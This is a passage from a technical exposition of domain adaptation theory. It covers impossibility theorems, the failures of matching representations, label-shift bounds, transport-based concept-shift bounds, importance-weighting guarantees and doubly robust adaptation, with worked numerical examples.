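A small λ is therefore an assumption that needs support from outside these data. A mail provider might argue that a good common rule exists because an employee with one page of instructions could sort both users' mail almost perfectly. That is sensible, but λ is defined over H, so the provider must also assume that H contains something close to that rule. Labelled target examples would help, since R_S(h) + R_T(h) is an upper bound on λ for any h in H. But someone with enough of them to estimate R_T(h) can use that estimate directly and doesn't need λ for that predictor.

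### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither a cleverer algorithm nor the assumption of covariate shift can make up for not knowing λ. Their learner gets a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and may use them in any way. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target risk is close to the lowest target risk in H. They examined three premises: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence, and a small λ.

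Covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee low risk on the target. In one example, 2,000 points along a line alternate between target and source, starting with the target. Each population is uniform over its own 1,000 points, and every source point has label 0. H contains the thresholds that predict 1 to the left of a cut and 0 to the right. As in the interleaved cells, the numbers of target and source points in any interval differ by at most one, so half of the divergence is 0.1%.

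Now let every target point have label 1 in target A and label 0 in target B. Covariate shift holds trivially for both, because the source and target populations share no inputs. H also contains a perfect predictor for each target, with the cut at one end of the line or the other. Any predictor's risks on A and B add up to 1, so for every possible pair of samples, the learner returns a predictor that is wrong on at least half of target A or on more than half of target B. One of these two outcomes has a probability of at least ½. So for every learner and all sample sizes, one of the two labellings gives a target risk of at least ½, the expected risk of random guessing, with probability at least ½. The joint error is 0 for target B and 99.9% for target A, and which value applies cannot be determined from the samples.

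The construction gives the populations no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues note that this isn't essential, because every missing point can be given a very small weight instead. If the target points together make up one millionth of the source, a sample of 10,000 source examples misses all of them with 99% probability. The weight has to depend on the sample size, since with unlimited source data the learner would eventually see a label at every target point.

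Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either without a small divergence. Suppose that 99% of the source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.99, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. The other 1% sits on closely spaced points between 0.99 and 1, all with label 1. The target lies entirely in the gaps between these points. If all target labels are 1, a cut at the right end makes no target errors and 2% source errors. If they are all 0, a cut at 0.97 makes no target errors and 1% source errors. λ is therefore at most 2% in both cases, but the learner can't tell them apart. The divergence is large because the interval from 0.99 to 1 contains the whole target but only 1% of the source.

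A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for low target risk, even with empirical risk minimisation on the source alone. The learned hypothesis has source risk at most λ plus a sampling term, so its target risk is at most 2λ + ½ · d_HΔH plus that term. Assuming covariate shift as well doesn't improve the worst case, and Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. They also describe two tasks with the same source and the same target inputs, where reweighting the source examples to resemble the target lets an otherwise failing learner succeed in one task but makes an otherwise successful learner fail in the other.

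These theorems are about the worst labelling for a given learner. They imply that a guarantee needs some assumption about target labels that can't be confirmed from the data. This doesn't mean that adaptation usually fails, and the paper says that it clearly works in practice.

### When matched representations backfire

Domain-adversarial networks lower the divergence by replacing each input x with learned features z = φ(x). The usual justification is that their training minimises the first two terms of the bound. However, once the predictor receives only φ(x), the joint error λ has to be recomputed over the predictors that use those features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that these predictors are a subset of the original class, so fixing φ can lower the divergence but cannot lower λ.

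*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises to its maximum. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from 3/2 up. A rule that assigns label 1 strictly between −½ and 3/2, and label 0 elsewhere, is correct on both populations, so λ = 0 if H contains the intervals.

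A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both populations uniform between 0 and 1, so any distance between them is zero. But the source input −0.2, which has label 1, and the target input 1.8, which has label 0, both map to 0.8. The same conflict occurs at every value of z. Any predictor on z is therefore wrong in exactly one of the populations at each point, and its source and target risks add up to 1. For example, the rule that predicts 1 only when z is above ½ makes no errors on the source and is wrong on the whole target.

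The bound still holds. For intervals on the original inputs, half of the divergence is 1 and λ is 0, while after the matching, half of the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. Their sum is the same, but the matching has moved all of it from a term that the learner can estimate to one that it can't. If the representation had sent each target input x to 2 − x, the populations would have matched just as well and the same rule would have been right everywhere. The training objective is zero for both representations.

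Johansson and colleagues produce the same failure just by dropping a variable. Their inputs are points in a square, with the source in the upper left and lower right quarters and the target in the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both populations and predicts the source labels perfectly. The rule based on the vertical coordinate also works on the target, but the rule based on the horizontal coordinate is wrong on every target point.

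### When label frequencies differ

In these examples, a good matching existed and training might have found it. But when label frequencies differ between the two populations, no perfect matching is good. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) describes a source with 50% dogs and a target with 25%. If the features have identical distributions in both, the classifier predicts "dog" equally often in both. A classifier with no source errors therefore predicts "dog" for 50% of target images. Only 25% are dogs, so it is wrong on at least 25% of target images.

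Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching and source errors. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture. Let J_Y be this distance between the label distributions and J_Z the distance between the feature distributions. If J_Y is at least J_Z, then for any predictor on the features

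R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ · (J_Y − J_Z)².

The argument compares how often each label occurs with how often the classifier predicts it. Within each population, these two frequencies can differ by at most the error rate. Between populations, the predicted frequencies can differ by at most as much as the feature distributions do. If the feature distributions match but the true label frequencies differ, the classifier must make errors in at least one population.

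For the dogs, with base-2 logarithms and perfect matching, the Jensen–Shannon lower bound is only 2.4 percentage points. Using half the L1 distance in the same argument gives R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T| − ½ · d₁, where ρ is the share of positive labels and d₁ is the L1 distance between the feature distributions. This bound is 25 points, about ten times as large.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the lower bound and calls matching methods "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". It proposes seeking features that have the same distribution within each label on the source and target, which lets the label frequencies differ. But checking this on the target again requires target labels.

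### Coverage instead of equality

Matching is also a stronger condition than adaptation needs. Under covariate shift, it is enough for the source to cover the target (overlap), even if their densities differ. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem in which the source covers the whole target with one in which it doesn't. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger in the first problem, even though that is the only one where source labels can determine the answer on the whole target.

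Their own bound measures missing coverage directly. It has three terms:

- the source risk, with each example weighted by the ratio of target to source density wherever the source density is at least some small ε, and by 1 elsewhere
- the largest possible loss times the extra probability that the target has where the source density is below ε
- an information-loss term, which is positive if the discarded details matter more for predicting target labels than for source labels

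For the messages in a new language, if φ is the identity and ε is below the source density of the familiar messages, the first term is 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and the second is 10%. The third term is zero because the identity discards nothing. The total is 13.6%, the same as in the direct calculation. For a representation that discards information, the third term depends on target labels and can't be estimated without them, so it has the role that λ had before.

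Johansson and colleagues tested the overlap argument on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The source had all ten digits, so it always covered the target. As they removed more digits from the target, domain-adversarial networks got steadily worse. When the researchers kept the learned features but refitted the last step on target labels, accuracy was almost as good as with full training on the target. So the features still contained the information needed to classify the target images, and the networks failed because the rule learned on the source did not fit the target.

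### The case for matching

Matching has had successes, some of them without any overlap. MNIST-M places the digits over random colour photographs, which never occur in plain MNIST. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which networks trained on MNIST alone classify over 55% of MNIST-M images correctly, networks that also use unlabelled MNIST-M images over 80%, and networks trained with MNIST-M labels over 95%. They read this as support for the assumption that some common representation predicts the labels well.

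Wu and colleagues ask which conditions would make such success predictable. They relax the matching so that the target density of the features can be up to 1 + β times the source density. Under this condition, a change in the feature distribution can add at most β · R_S(h) to the risk. This addition is zero for a predictor with no source errors. In the dog and cat example, β = 0.5 is enough to allow a perfect classifier, because cats are 1.5 times as frequent in the target. In general, choosing β requires some idea of the target's label frequencies.

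This relaxation removes the forced errors, but it doesn't stop a representation from putting target dogs where the source has cats. To exclude that, Wu and colleagues add a condition on the geometry of the inputs. Suppose that source cats and source dogs are at least Δ apart in feature space and that φ stretches distances by at most a factor L. If a chain of target inputs leads from a target dog to a dog of a kind that the source also contains, with every step shorter than Δ/L, the features can't jump across the gap along the way. Their example has small and medium animals in the source and medium and large ones in the target. The theorem is

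R_T(h) ≤ (1 + β) · R_S(h) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃,

where δ₁ is the share of the target that violates the density limit, δ₂ is the share of the source outside the two separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable chain. As an illustration, a source risk of 4% with β = 0.5, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1% and δ₃ = 2% gives a bound of 14%.

Everything in this bound except δ₃ can be estimated without target labels. The chain condition can't be checked without them, because it requires both ends of the chain to have the same label. It is still a better kind of assumption than a small λ on learned features, because it concerns only the data and can be judged before training, whereas λ changes with every representation that training might produce. The condition fails in the example of Zhao and colleagues, where the target inputs lie one unit away from the source.

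In the experiments, relaxed matching mostly helped when label frequencies differed. On synthetic data with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, training on the source alone reached 89.4% accuracy and standard domain-adversarial training 59.1%. Most relaxed versions with β of 2 or more exceeded 99%. On two sets of real digits (MNIST as source, USPS as target), the results were:

| Target digits | Source only | Standard matching | Relaxed versions |
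|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6–81.0% |
| 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7–67.5% |
| all ten | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3–82.0% |

Some relaxed versions did worse than training on the source alone, and picking the best one requires target labels. In the opposite direction, from USPS to MNIST, standard matching did better than source-only training on the digits 5–9 (37.1% against 30.3%), so matching can still help overall when label frequencies differ.

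### Replacing λ with something estimable

Another response is to replace λ with an explicit measure of concept shift. Zhao and colleagues did this with an upper bound that contains the same labelling term as the L1 bound, the average difference between f_S and f_T. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that this average may have no definite value. Where the source has no inputs, f_S(x) is arbitrary, so an average over target inputs can take almost any value. An average over source inputs has the same problem if some of those inputs never occur in the target.

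Their remedy is to compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They pair source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one population onto the other, which also defines the Wasserstein distance. Chen and Xia use the entropic version, which adds a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. They define covariate shift, C_X, as the resulting transport cost. Concept shift, C_Y, is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions at the two ends of a pair. Their bound is

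R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L_h · L₁ · C_X + L₂ · C_Y,

where L_h is the maximum slope of the predictor, and L₁ and L₂ are the maximum slopes of the loss with respect to the prediction and the label. It covers regression and noisy labels as well as classification, and it contains no λ.

In the interleaved cells, transport pairs each even cell with the odd cell to its left, so C_X is 0.01 if we ignore the penalty. With the threshold at 0.37 in both populations, the labels differ in one pair out of fifty, so C_Y is 0.02. With reversed target labels, C_Y is 0.98. Both targets have the same unlabelled data, so C_Y, like λ, can't be estimated from it.

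Estimating C_X requires only inputs from both populations, but estimating C_Y also requires labelled examples from the target. The estimator of C_Y takes the pairing of the sampled inputs and averages the distance between the observed source and target labels in each pair. Chen and Xia write that their method enables "accurate pre-deployment error prediction", but this holds only for someone who has already collected labels from the population where the model will be deployed. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a direct bound on target risk from the same labels and requires no slopes. Unlike that direct bound, the transport bound separates the contribution of changed inputs from that of changed labels.

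Noisy labels inflate the estimate of C_Y. If the populations are identical and one label in ten is flipped at random, true concept shift is zero, but the labels of two near-identical inputs differ 18% of the time. The obvious estimate of C_X is much too high in high dimensions, where even two samples from the same population are far apart. Chen and Xia split each sample in half and use the distances within each population to correct for this. The corrected value can fall below the true one, so the number they report is an estimate of a bound and may not be an upper limit.

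Their 2026 revision, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, keeps the bound and both estimators, and still requires target labels. Its convergence theorem for the corrected C_X sets the entropy penalty to zero, while the theorem for C_Y requires a positive penalty. The experiments use the same positive value for both. Both theorems contain constants that depend on the unknown distributions, so a practitioner can't use the theorems to calculate a margin of error.

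Both papers test the method on data from a public contest to predict how mutations affect the temperature stability of enzymes. The data cover 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. The 2025 version trained a small network on the largest family and used the other 179 as targets. The revision trained on 60 families and used the other 120 as targets. In both, the estimated bound was close to the measured error across families. The revision attributes the contestants' poor results mainly to concept shift.

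The revision adds two image tasks and measures the shifts in both on the network's learned features. On ColoredMNIST, where the colours of the digits change between populations, the estimated bound tracked the test error during training. On PACS, which has 9,991 images in several artistic styles, the bound was looser but followed the same trend. On synthetic data, the bound was tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues once the shift was large. This comparison was only possible on synthetic data because the older bound requires the true labelling functions at inputs where one population has no examples.

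## Bounds from density ratios

The joint error λ is not needed if covariate shift and overlap both hold. The source and target populations then differ only in how often each input occurs, so source labels determine the target risk of every predictor.

Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities, or densities, of input x in the two populations, and p(y|x) the shared probability of label y given x. The density ratio is w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). For any predictor h with loss ℓ,

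R_T(h) = Σ_x p_T(x) · Σ_y p(y|x) · ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ_x p_S(x) · w(x) · Σ_y p(y|x) · ℓ(h(x), y) = E_S[ w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ].

The first line uses covariate shift, because it puts the source's p(y|x) into the target risk. The second uses overlap, because it divides by p_S(x). The target risk is therefore the source risk with each loss multiplied by w(x). Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000, replaces the expectation with the average over the labelled source sample:

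R̂_w(h) = (1/m_S) · Σ_i w(x_i) · ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

For a fixed h this average is unbiased, meaning its expected value is R_T(h) at any sample size. The estimate from a single sample can still be far off. Suppose a few source users do write in the new language, which makes up 0.1% of source messages and 10% of target messages. Messages in the new language then have a weight of 100, and all others have a weight of about 0.9. If the filter errs on 20% of messages in the new language and 4% of the rest, its target risk is 5.6%. A sample of 10,000 source messages contains only about ten in the new language, and each error on one of them adds one percentage point to the weighted average. In 14% of samples there are no such errors, and the estimate is only about 3.6%.

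### Weights with an upper limit

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how much these fluctuations cost when w is known exactly and losses lie between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then no weighted loss does either, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_T(h) − R̂_w(h)| ≤ M · √( ln(2/δ) / (2 · m_S) ).

For the filter, M is 100 and the margin is 136 points, so the bound is vacuous. But only one source message in a thousand has the large weight. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account because it uses the variance of the weighted loss as well as its maximum. It leads to

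R_T(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M · ln(1/δ) / (3 · m_S) + √( 2 · d₂ · ln(1/δ) / m_S ).

Here d₂ is the second moment of the weights, E_S[w²]. (It has nothing to do with the VC dimension d.) The same quantity comes from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, indexed by an order α. The exponential of the divergence of the target from the source is

d_α = ( E_T[ w^(α−1) ] )^(1/(α−1)).

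d_α is a kind of average of the weights over the target, and a higher α puts more emphasis on the largest ones. At order 2 it is the ordinary average of w over the target, which equals E_S[w²]. As α grows without limit, d_α approaches the maximum weight M, and as α approaches 1, its logarithm approaches the KL divergence. It never decreases as α rises, so d₂ is at most M. The variance of the weights over the source is d₂ − 1, so d₂ is 1 when the two populations have the same input distribution.

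For the filter, d₂ is 10.8 and the margin falls from 136 points to 10.0. If the weighted error on the sample is 5.6%, the target risk is at most 15.6%. This is slightly worse than the worst-case bound of 14.7% for a source with no messages in the new language. Ten examples of a language are too few to improve on the assumption that the filter misclassifies every message in it. With 100,000 source messages, the margin is 2.7 points and the bound is 8.3%, well below 14.7%.

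For a finite class, the union bound adds ln|H| to ln(1/δ) in both terms. Cortes and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that some dependence on d₂ is unavoidable. If H contains a predictor that is wrong on every input, and the variance of the weights is at least M²/m_S, then with some fixed positive probability the weighted error of at least one member of H differs from its expected value by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4 · m_S)). The always-wrong predictor's weighted error is the average weight in the sample, which has expected value 1 but fluctuates more when the variance of w is larger.

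### Gaussian inputs

The weights are unbounded for many pairs of distributions. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, calls the assumption of bounded weights so restrictive "as to be useless". His example is two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but the weight grows without limit as x increases. The huge weights occur only at inputs that are extremely rare in both populations, and the second moment of the weights is only 1.0025.

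A change of variance is more dangerous. Suppose that source inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and target inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance v. Then

w(x) = (1/√v) · exp( x² · (1 − 1/v) / 2 ),

and integrating w² over the source gives d₂ = 1/√( v · (2 − v) ) for v below 2. From v = 2 upwards the integral diverges, because the squared weight then grows at least as fast as the source density falls.

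| Target variance | Largest weight | Second moment d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | unlimited | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | unlimited | 2.29 |
| 1.99 | unlimited | 7.09 |
| 2 or more | unlimited | infinite |

For weights without an upper limit but with a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √d₂ · ( (p · ln(2e · m_S/p) + ln(4/δ)) / m_S )^(3/8).

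Here p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions and equals d for 0-1 loss with fixed labels. The theorem also requires every weight to be nonzero. For thresholds of both orientations (p = 2), 10,000 source examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 27 points at a target variance of 1.5 and 38 points at 1.9. Vapnik's margin for the same class without shift is 5 points.

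Much of that difference has little to do with the shift, since the formula gives 25 points even when d₂ is 1. With the exponent 3/8, halving the margin takes about six times as many examples instead of four. The exponent comes from the last step of the proof, which simplifies the bound by replacing an expression containing a logarithm with a power. Cortes and colleagues also give a more precise version that converges faster but is harder to read.

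The theorem gives no bound at a target variance of 2, even though the two populations aren't very different. Half of their L1 distance is 0.17, so under covariate shift the source and target risks of any predictor differ by at most 17 percentage points. An infinite second moment therefore means only that the weighted average is an unreliable estimate of target risk, and the plain source average can still give a valid bound.

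Cortes and colleagues tested importance weighting on both sides of this limit. Source and target were mixtures of two Gaussians in the plane, inputs inside a circle were labelled positive, and the learner chose among lines tangent to the circle. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the limit of 0.71, the error fell fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. They calculate that when it is 0.1 times the target's, the weight of the most extreme example grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a few such examples determine which predictor the learner picks.

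### Trading variance for bias

Practitioners often replace w(x) with smaller weights u(x). The bound must then include the loss that u leaves out, as a bias of up to E_S|w(x) − u(x)|. For the filter, capping the weight of the new language at 50 reduces the sampling margin from 10.0 to 5.5 points but adds a possible bias of 5 points, so the total hardly changes. When Cortes and colleagues tested capping, it made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of weights, and then the results got worse. The error fell faster than with the exact weights when they grouped examples of similar weight and gave each group its average weight.

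Another common remedy is to divide every weight by the sum of the weights in the sample. This keeps each weight from exceeding 1 but makes the estimate biased. It also doesn't help when the target lies far from the source. The original weights in a typical sample are then all close to zero, so the estimated probabilities of an event and its complement are both close to zero. After normalising, the largest weight usually exceeds the sum of all the others.

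*A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Zhang, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) describes two smoother alternatives. One raises w to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides the target density by a mixture of both densities, which keeps every weight below a chosen limit. Both need a tuning parameter, and ordinary cross-validation on source data is a poor way to choose it because it measures error on the source, not the target.

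### The weight ratio

A bound on the weights also gives a guarantee for learners that don't use them. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, defines the weight ratio C as the smallest value of P_S(B)/P_T(B) over the sets B in some family that have positive target probability. It is the factor by which a target event can shrink in the source. If the family consists of all single inputs, C is 1/M, and the identity for the target risk immediately gives

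R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) / C.

A source risk of at most Cε guarantees a target risk of at most ε. If some member of H makes no source errors, empirical risk minimisation can reach this source risk with on the order of (d · ln(1/(Cε)) + ln(1/δ))/(Cε) source examples and no target data. Apart from the logarithm, that is 1/C times as many examples as reaching a source risk of ε would take. The guarantee is useless when the source risk can't be made that small. For the filter, C is 0.01, so a source risk of 4% gives a bound of 400% on the target risk.

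For Gaussian inputs with v above 1, C is zero because the weights are unbounded. One way around this is to consider only events with non-negligible target probability. At a target variance of 2, any set with target probability of at least 5% has source probability of at least 0.56%. If each input has a fixed label, a predictor with source risk below 0.56% therefore has target risk below 5%, even though the weights' second moment is infinite.

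A favourable weight ratio does not make adaptation easy in general. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that knows a class with VC dimension 1, one of whose members makes no errors on the target. Covariate shift holds, and C is at least ½. As Ben-David's talk gives the result, for ε + δ < ½ there are such classes for which no algorithm can guarantee a target risk of ε with failure probability δ if

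m_S + u < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where u counts only unlabelled target inputs and |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 10¹² possible inputs and ε = δ = 5%, that means almost 900,000 examples for a class that would normally need very few.

This result is consistent with the bounds for importance weighting, because those bounds assume that w is known. Since C ≥ ½, no weight exceeds 2, so if w were known, weighted empirical risk minimisation would succeed here with a sample whose size does not depend on |X|. Without w, the learner has to find out which inputs are more common in the target, and samples much smaller than √|X| may contain hardly any input twice. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which almost the same total number of examples is enough and most of them can be unlabelled target inputs. The number of labelled source examples needed then returns to the usual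 dependence on the VC dimension.

Stronger assumptions about the labels can replace knowledge of the weights. Ben-David reports a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. The guarantee requires a positive weight ratio and labels that rarely change between nearby inputs. Its sampling term shrinks only as m_S^(−1/(p+1)) for p features, so with ten features, halving it takes 2,048 times as many source examples.

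### When the weights are estimates

In practice, a learner has to estimate w from unlabelled inputs. Shalizi compares this to estimating a probability density, which is very hard with many features. Suppose that the learner uses an estimate g in place of w. For losses between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that

½ · R_T(h)² ≤ ( E_S[ g(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ] )² + E_S[ (g(x) − w(x))² ].

If the reweighted source risk is 4% and the root-mean-square error of the weights is 0.1, the target risk is at most 15%. Zhang and colleagues use the inequality to train the weights and the predictor together, because the usual approach of fitting the weights first minimises their error without accounting for the reweighted risk.

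Using it as a guarantee is harder. Expanding the last term gives

E_S[(g − w)²] = E_S[g²] − 2 · E_T[g] + E_S[w²].

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the first two parts. The last part, d₂, doesn't depend on g, so training can ignore it, but computing the bound requires it. Because the left side is never negative, d₂ is at least 2 · E_T[g] − E_S[g²] for every g. Trying more functions g can raise this lower limit, but it never gives an upper limit. Using the lower limit in place of d₂ can make the bound too small, as could using a trained domain classifier to estimate the divergence. For example, when the target variance is 2, d₂ is infinite, but every bounded g gives a finite value.

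Theory for estimated weights is still developing. *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Yu et al., 2026) analyses how the errors of two standard density-ratio estimators affect the final classifier. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Blasiok, 2026) states that guarantees for algorithms in this area "remain sparse", and studies the simpler problem of estimating a function's average over the target distribution.

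### Doubly robust adaptation

Doubly robust adaptation, which Kato and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the result less sensitive to errors in the weights. It starts with two pilot estimates: ŵ for the density ratio and f̂₀ for the regression function f*, the expected label given an input. For squared loss, it then chooses the f that minimises

(1/m_S) · Σ_i ŵ(x_i) · [ (y_i − f(x_i))² − (f̂₀(x_i) − f(x_i))² ] + (1/u) · Σ_j (f̂₀(x_j) − f(x_j))².

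The second sum runs over the unlabelled target inputs and treats the pilot's predictions as labels. The first sum runs over the source examples and corrects for the difference between the pilot's predictions and their real labels. If f̂₀ is exact, the expected correction is the same for every f, so errors in ŵ don't affect the choice of f. If ŵ is exact, the terms with f̂₀ cancel in expectation, leaving the target risk.

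Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved the first bounds for this method at finite sample sizes. (The manuscript of the same title (2026), submitted to the conference ALT, also contains the main theorem.) They assume that f* belongs to the class F of candidate functions, that labels and members of F lie between −1 and 1, and that both pilots are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess target risk is then at most

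4 · ‖ŵ − w‖ · ‖f̂₀ − f*‖ + sampling terms,

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square error over source inputs. The sampling terms include the Rademacher complexity of F and terms of order √(ln(1/δ)/m_S) and √(ln(1/δ)/u). The product arises because the bias of the method is 2 · E_S[(ŵ − w)(f* − f̂₀)(f̂ − f*)], where f̂ is the chosen function. The last factor is at most 2 in size, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the other two.

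If both pilot errors shrink only as n^(−1/4), where n is the smaller sample size, their product shrinks as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the sampling terms. With plain importance weighting, the error in ŵ enters the bound on its own, so that error would have to shrink as n^(−1/2). The theorem treats the pilots as fixed, so the learner has to fit them on separate data, for example on half of each sample.

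The constants are too large for practical use. If ŵ is at most 2, f̂₀ is at most 1 in size, and there are 10,000 examples of each kind, one of the sampling terms alone is 2.1 at 95% confidence, while a function that predicts 0 everywhere has an excess risk of at most 1. The theorem also bounds only the excess risk. Lee and Ma require only that the two populations have the same expected label for each input, so the label noise, which is part of the target risk, may be larger in the target population.

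Their other theorem bounds the excess risk at order 1/n for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters r. The model must contain f*, its derivatives must be bounded, the criterion must have a single minimum, and the samples must be large enough. Up to constants and a logarithm, the bound is Tr(I_S · I_T⁻¹)/m_S + r/u. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move from their true values. The first term is large if some combination of the parameters affects predictions much more on source inputs than on target inputs.

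The 1/n rate holds if, in addition to the other conditions, the product of the pilot errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Lee and Ma state that the rate holds however inaccurate the pilots are, but a simple example contradicts this. Suppose that f*(x) = θ* · x, the pilot regression predicts 0 everywhere, and ŵ is 1 everywhere. As both samples grow, the estimated slope approaches θ* · E_S[x²]/E_T[x²]. If the mean square of the inputs is 1.5 times as large in the target as in the source, this limit is two thirds of the true slope, and the excess risk does not fall to zero. This is consistent with the product bound, because neither pilot error shrinks.

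### Where the assumptions fail

The covariate shift assumption can't be checked without target labels. If every target label were reversed, as in the argument about λ, the density ratio and the weighted source error would stay the same, but a filter with a weighted error of 5.6% would be wrong on 94.4% of target messages.

Knowing how the data arose can support the assumption. Cortes and colleagues mention lenders, who see defaults only among the customers they gave credit to. If a lender decided only on the recorded features of each application, the chance of default given those features is the same for accepted and rejected applicants. But if the lender turned down everyone below a certain income, there is no overlap below that income, and no weighting of the accepted customers can make up for it.

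With images and text, overlap often fails, as with plain digits and digits on photographs. Even when it holds formally, the weights can be unmanageably large. The second moments of the weights multiply across independent features. If each feature has a source variance of 1 and a target variance of 1.5, d₂ is 1.15 for one feature, 4.2 for ten and about 1.8 million for a hundred.

Using fewer features lowers d₂, which is one attraction of sparse predictors, but it can break the covariate shift assumption. In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, weights based on the horizontal coordinate alone all equal 1, so weighting cannot reveal that the best source rule on that coordinate fails on the whole target.

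## How source and target sample sizes enter the bound

In the bound on target risk for a source-trained predictor, more labelled source examples (m_S) reduce the margin of error on the source risk, and more unlabelled inputs (u from each population) reduce the margin of error on the divergence. The number of labelled target examples (m_T) does not appear in this bound, but those examples help by letting the learner rely less on source data.

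How many examples this takes depends mainly on the VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues ran their 2010 experiments with linear rules on 1,600 counts of words and word pairs, so d = 1,601. For this class and δ = 0.05, the sampling terms fall to 10 percentage points at the following sizes:

| Term | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Source risk, from a fresh test set | 185 labelled source examples |
| Source risk, from the training sample | 1.35 million labelled source examples |
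| Divergence, with the constant 4 printed in the 2010 theorem | 98 million unlabelled examples per population |
| Divergence, with the constant 2 that is sufficient | 23 million unlabelled examples per population |

With ten features (d = 11), the last figure falls to about 110,000. These margins have to hold for every possible pair of populations, so the estimates from a particular sample may be far more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

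Even if all these samples were infinite, the bound would still be R_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ. For the spam filter and the new language, this equals 14% plus λ if two members of H disagree exactly on the messages in that language.

### Weighting the two labelled samples

In 2007 Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, analysed a learner that trains on both labelled samples. It picks the member ĥ of H that minimises

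R̂_α(h) = α · R̂_T(h) + (1 − α) · R̂_S(h)

for some weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the learner uses only source labels, and at α = 1 only target labels. Pooling all the examples with equal weight corresponds to α = m_T/(m_T + m_S).

Let A stand for ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ. The proof of the source-only bound works in both directions, so the source and target risks of any h differ by at most A. The weighted risk R_α(h) therefore differs from R_T(h) by at most (1 − α) · A. Suppose also that R̂_α(h) is within ε of R_α(h) for every member of H, and let h_T be the member with the lowest target risk. As within a single population, R_α(ĥ) is then at most R_α(h_T) + 2ε, so

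R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_α(ĥ) + (1 − α) · A

≤ R_α(h_T) + 2ε + (1 − α) · A

≤ R_T(h_T) + 2ε + 2(1 − α) · A.

The result is an excess-risk bound, so it contains the unknown risk of h_T.

The size of ε depends on how much a single example can change the weighted average. One target example can change it by α/m_T, and one source example by (1 − α)/m_S. Hoeffding's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these amounts over all examples, which is

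V = α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S.

For an ordinary average of n losses, V is 1/n, so 1/V acts as an effective sample size. With 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples, the effective sample size is 3,500 when every example has equal weight (α = 0.29), 2,857 at α = 0.5 and 1,229 at α = 0.9. Moving weight to the target reduces the bias from the source but makes less use of the source examples.

Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues puts these pieces together. With m = m_S + m_T, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

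R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_T) + 4 · √V · √( 2d · ln(2m + 2) + 2 · ln(8/δ) ) + 2(1 − α) · A,

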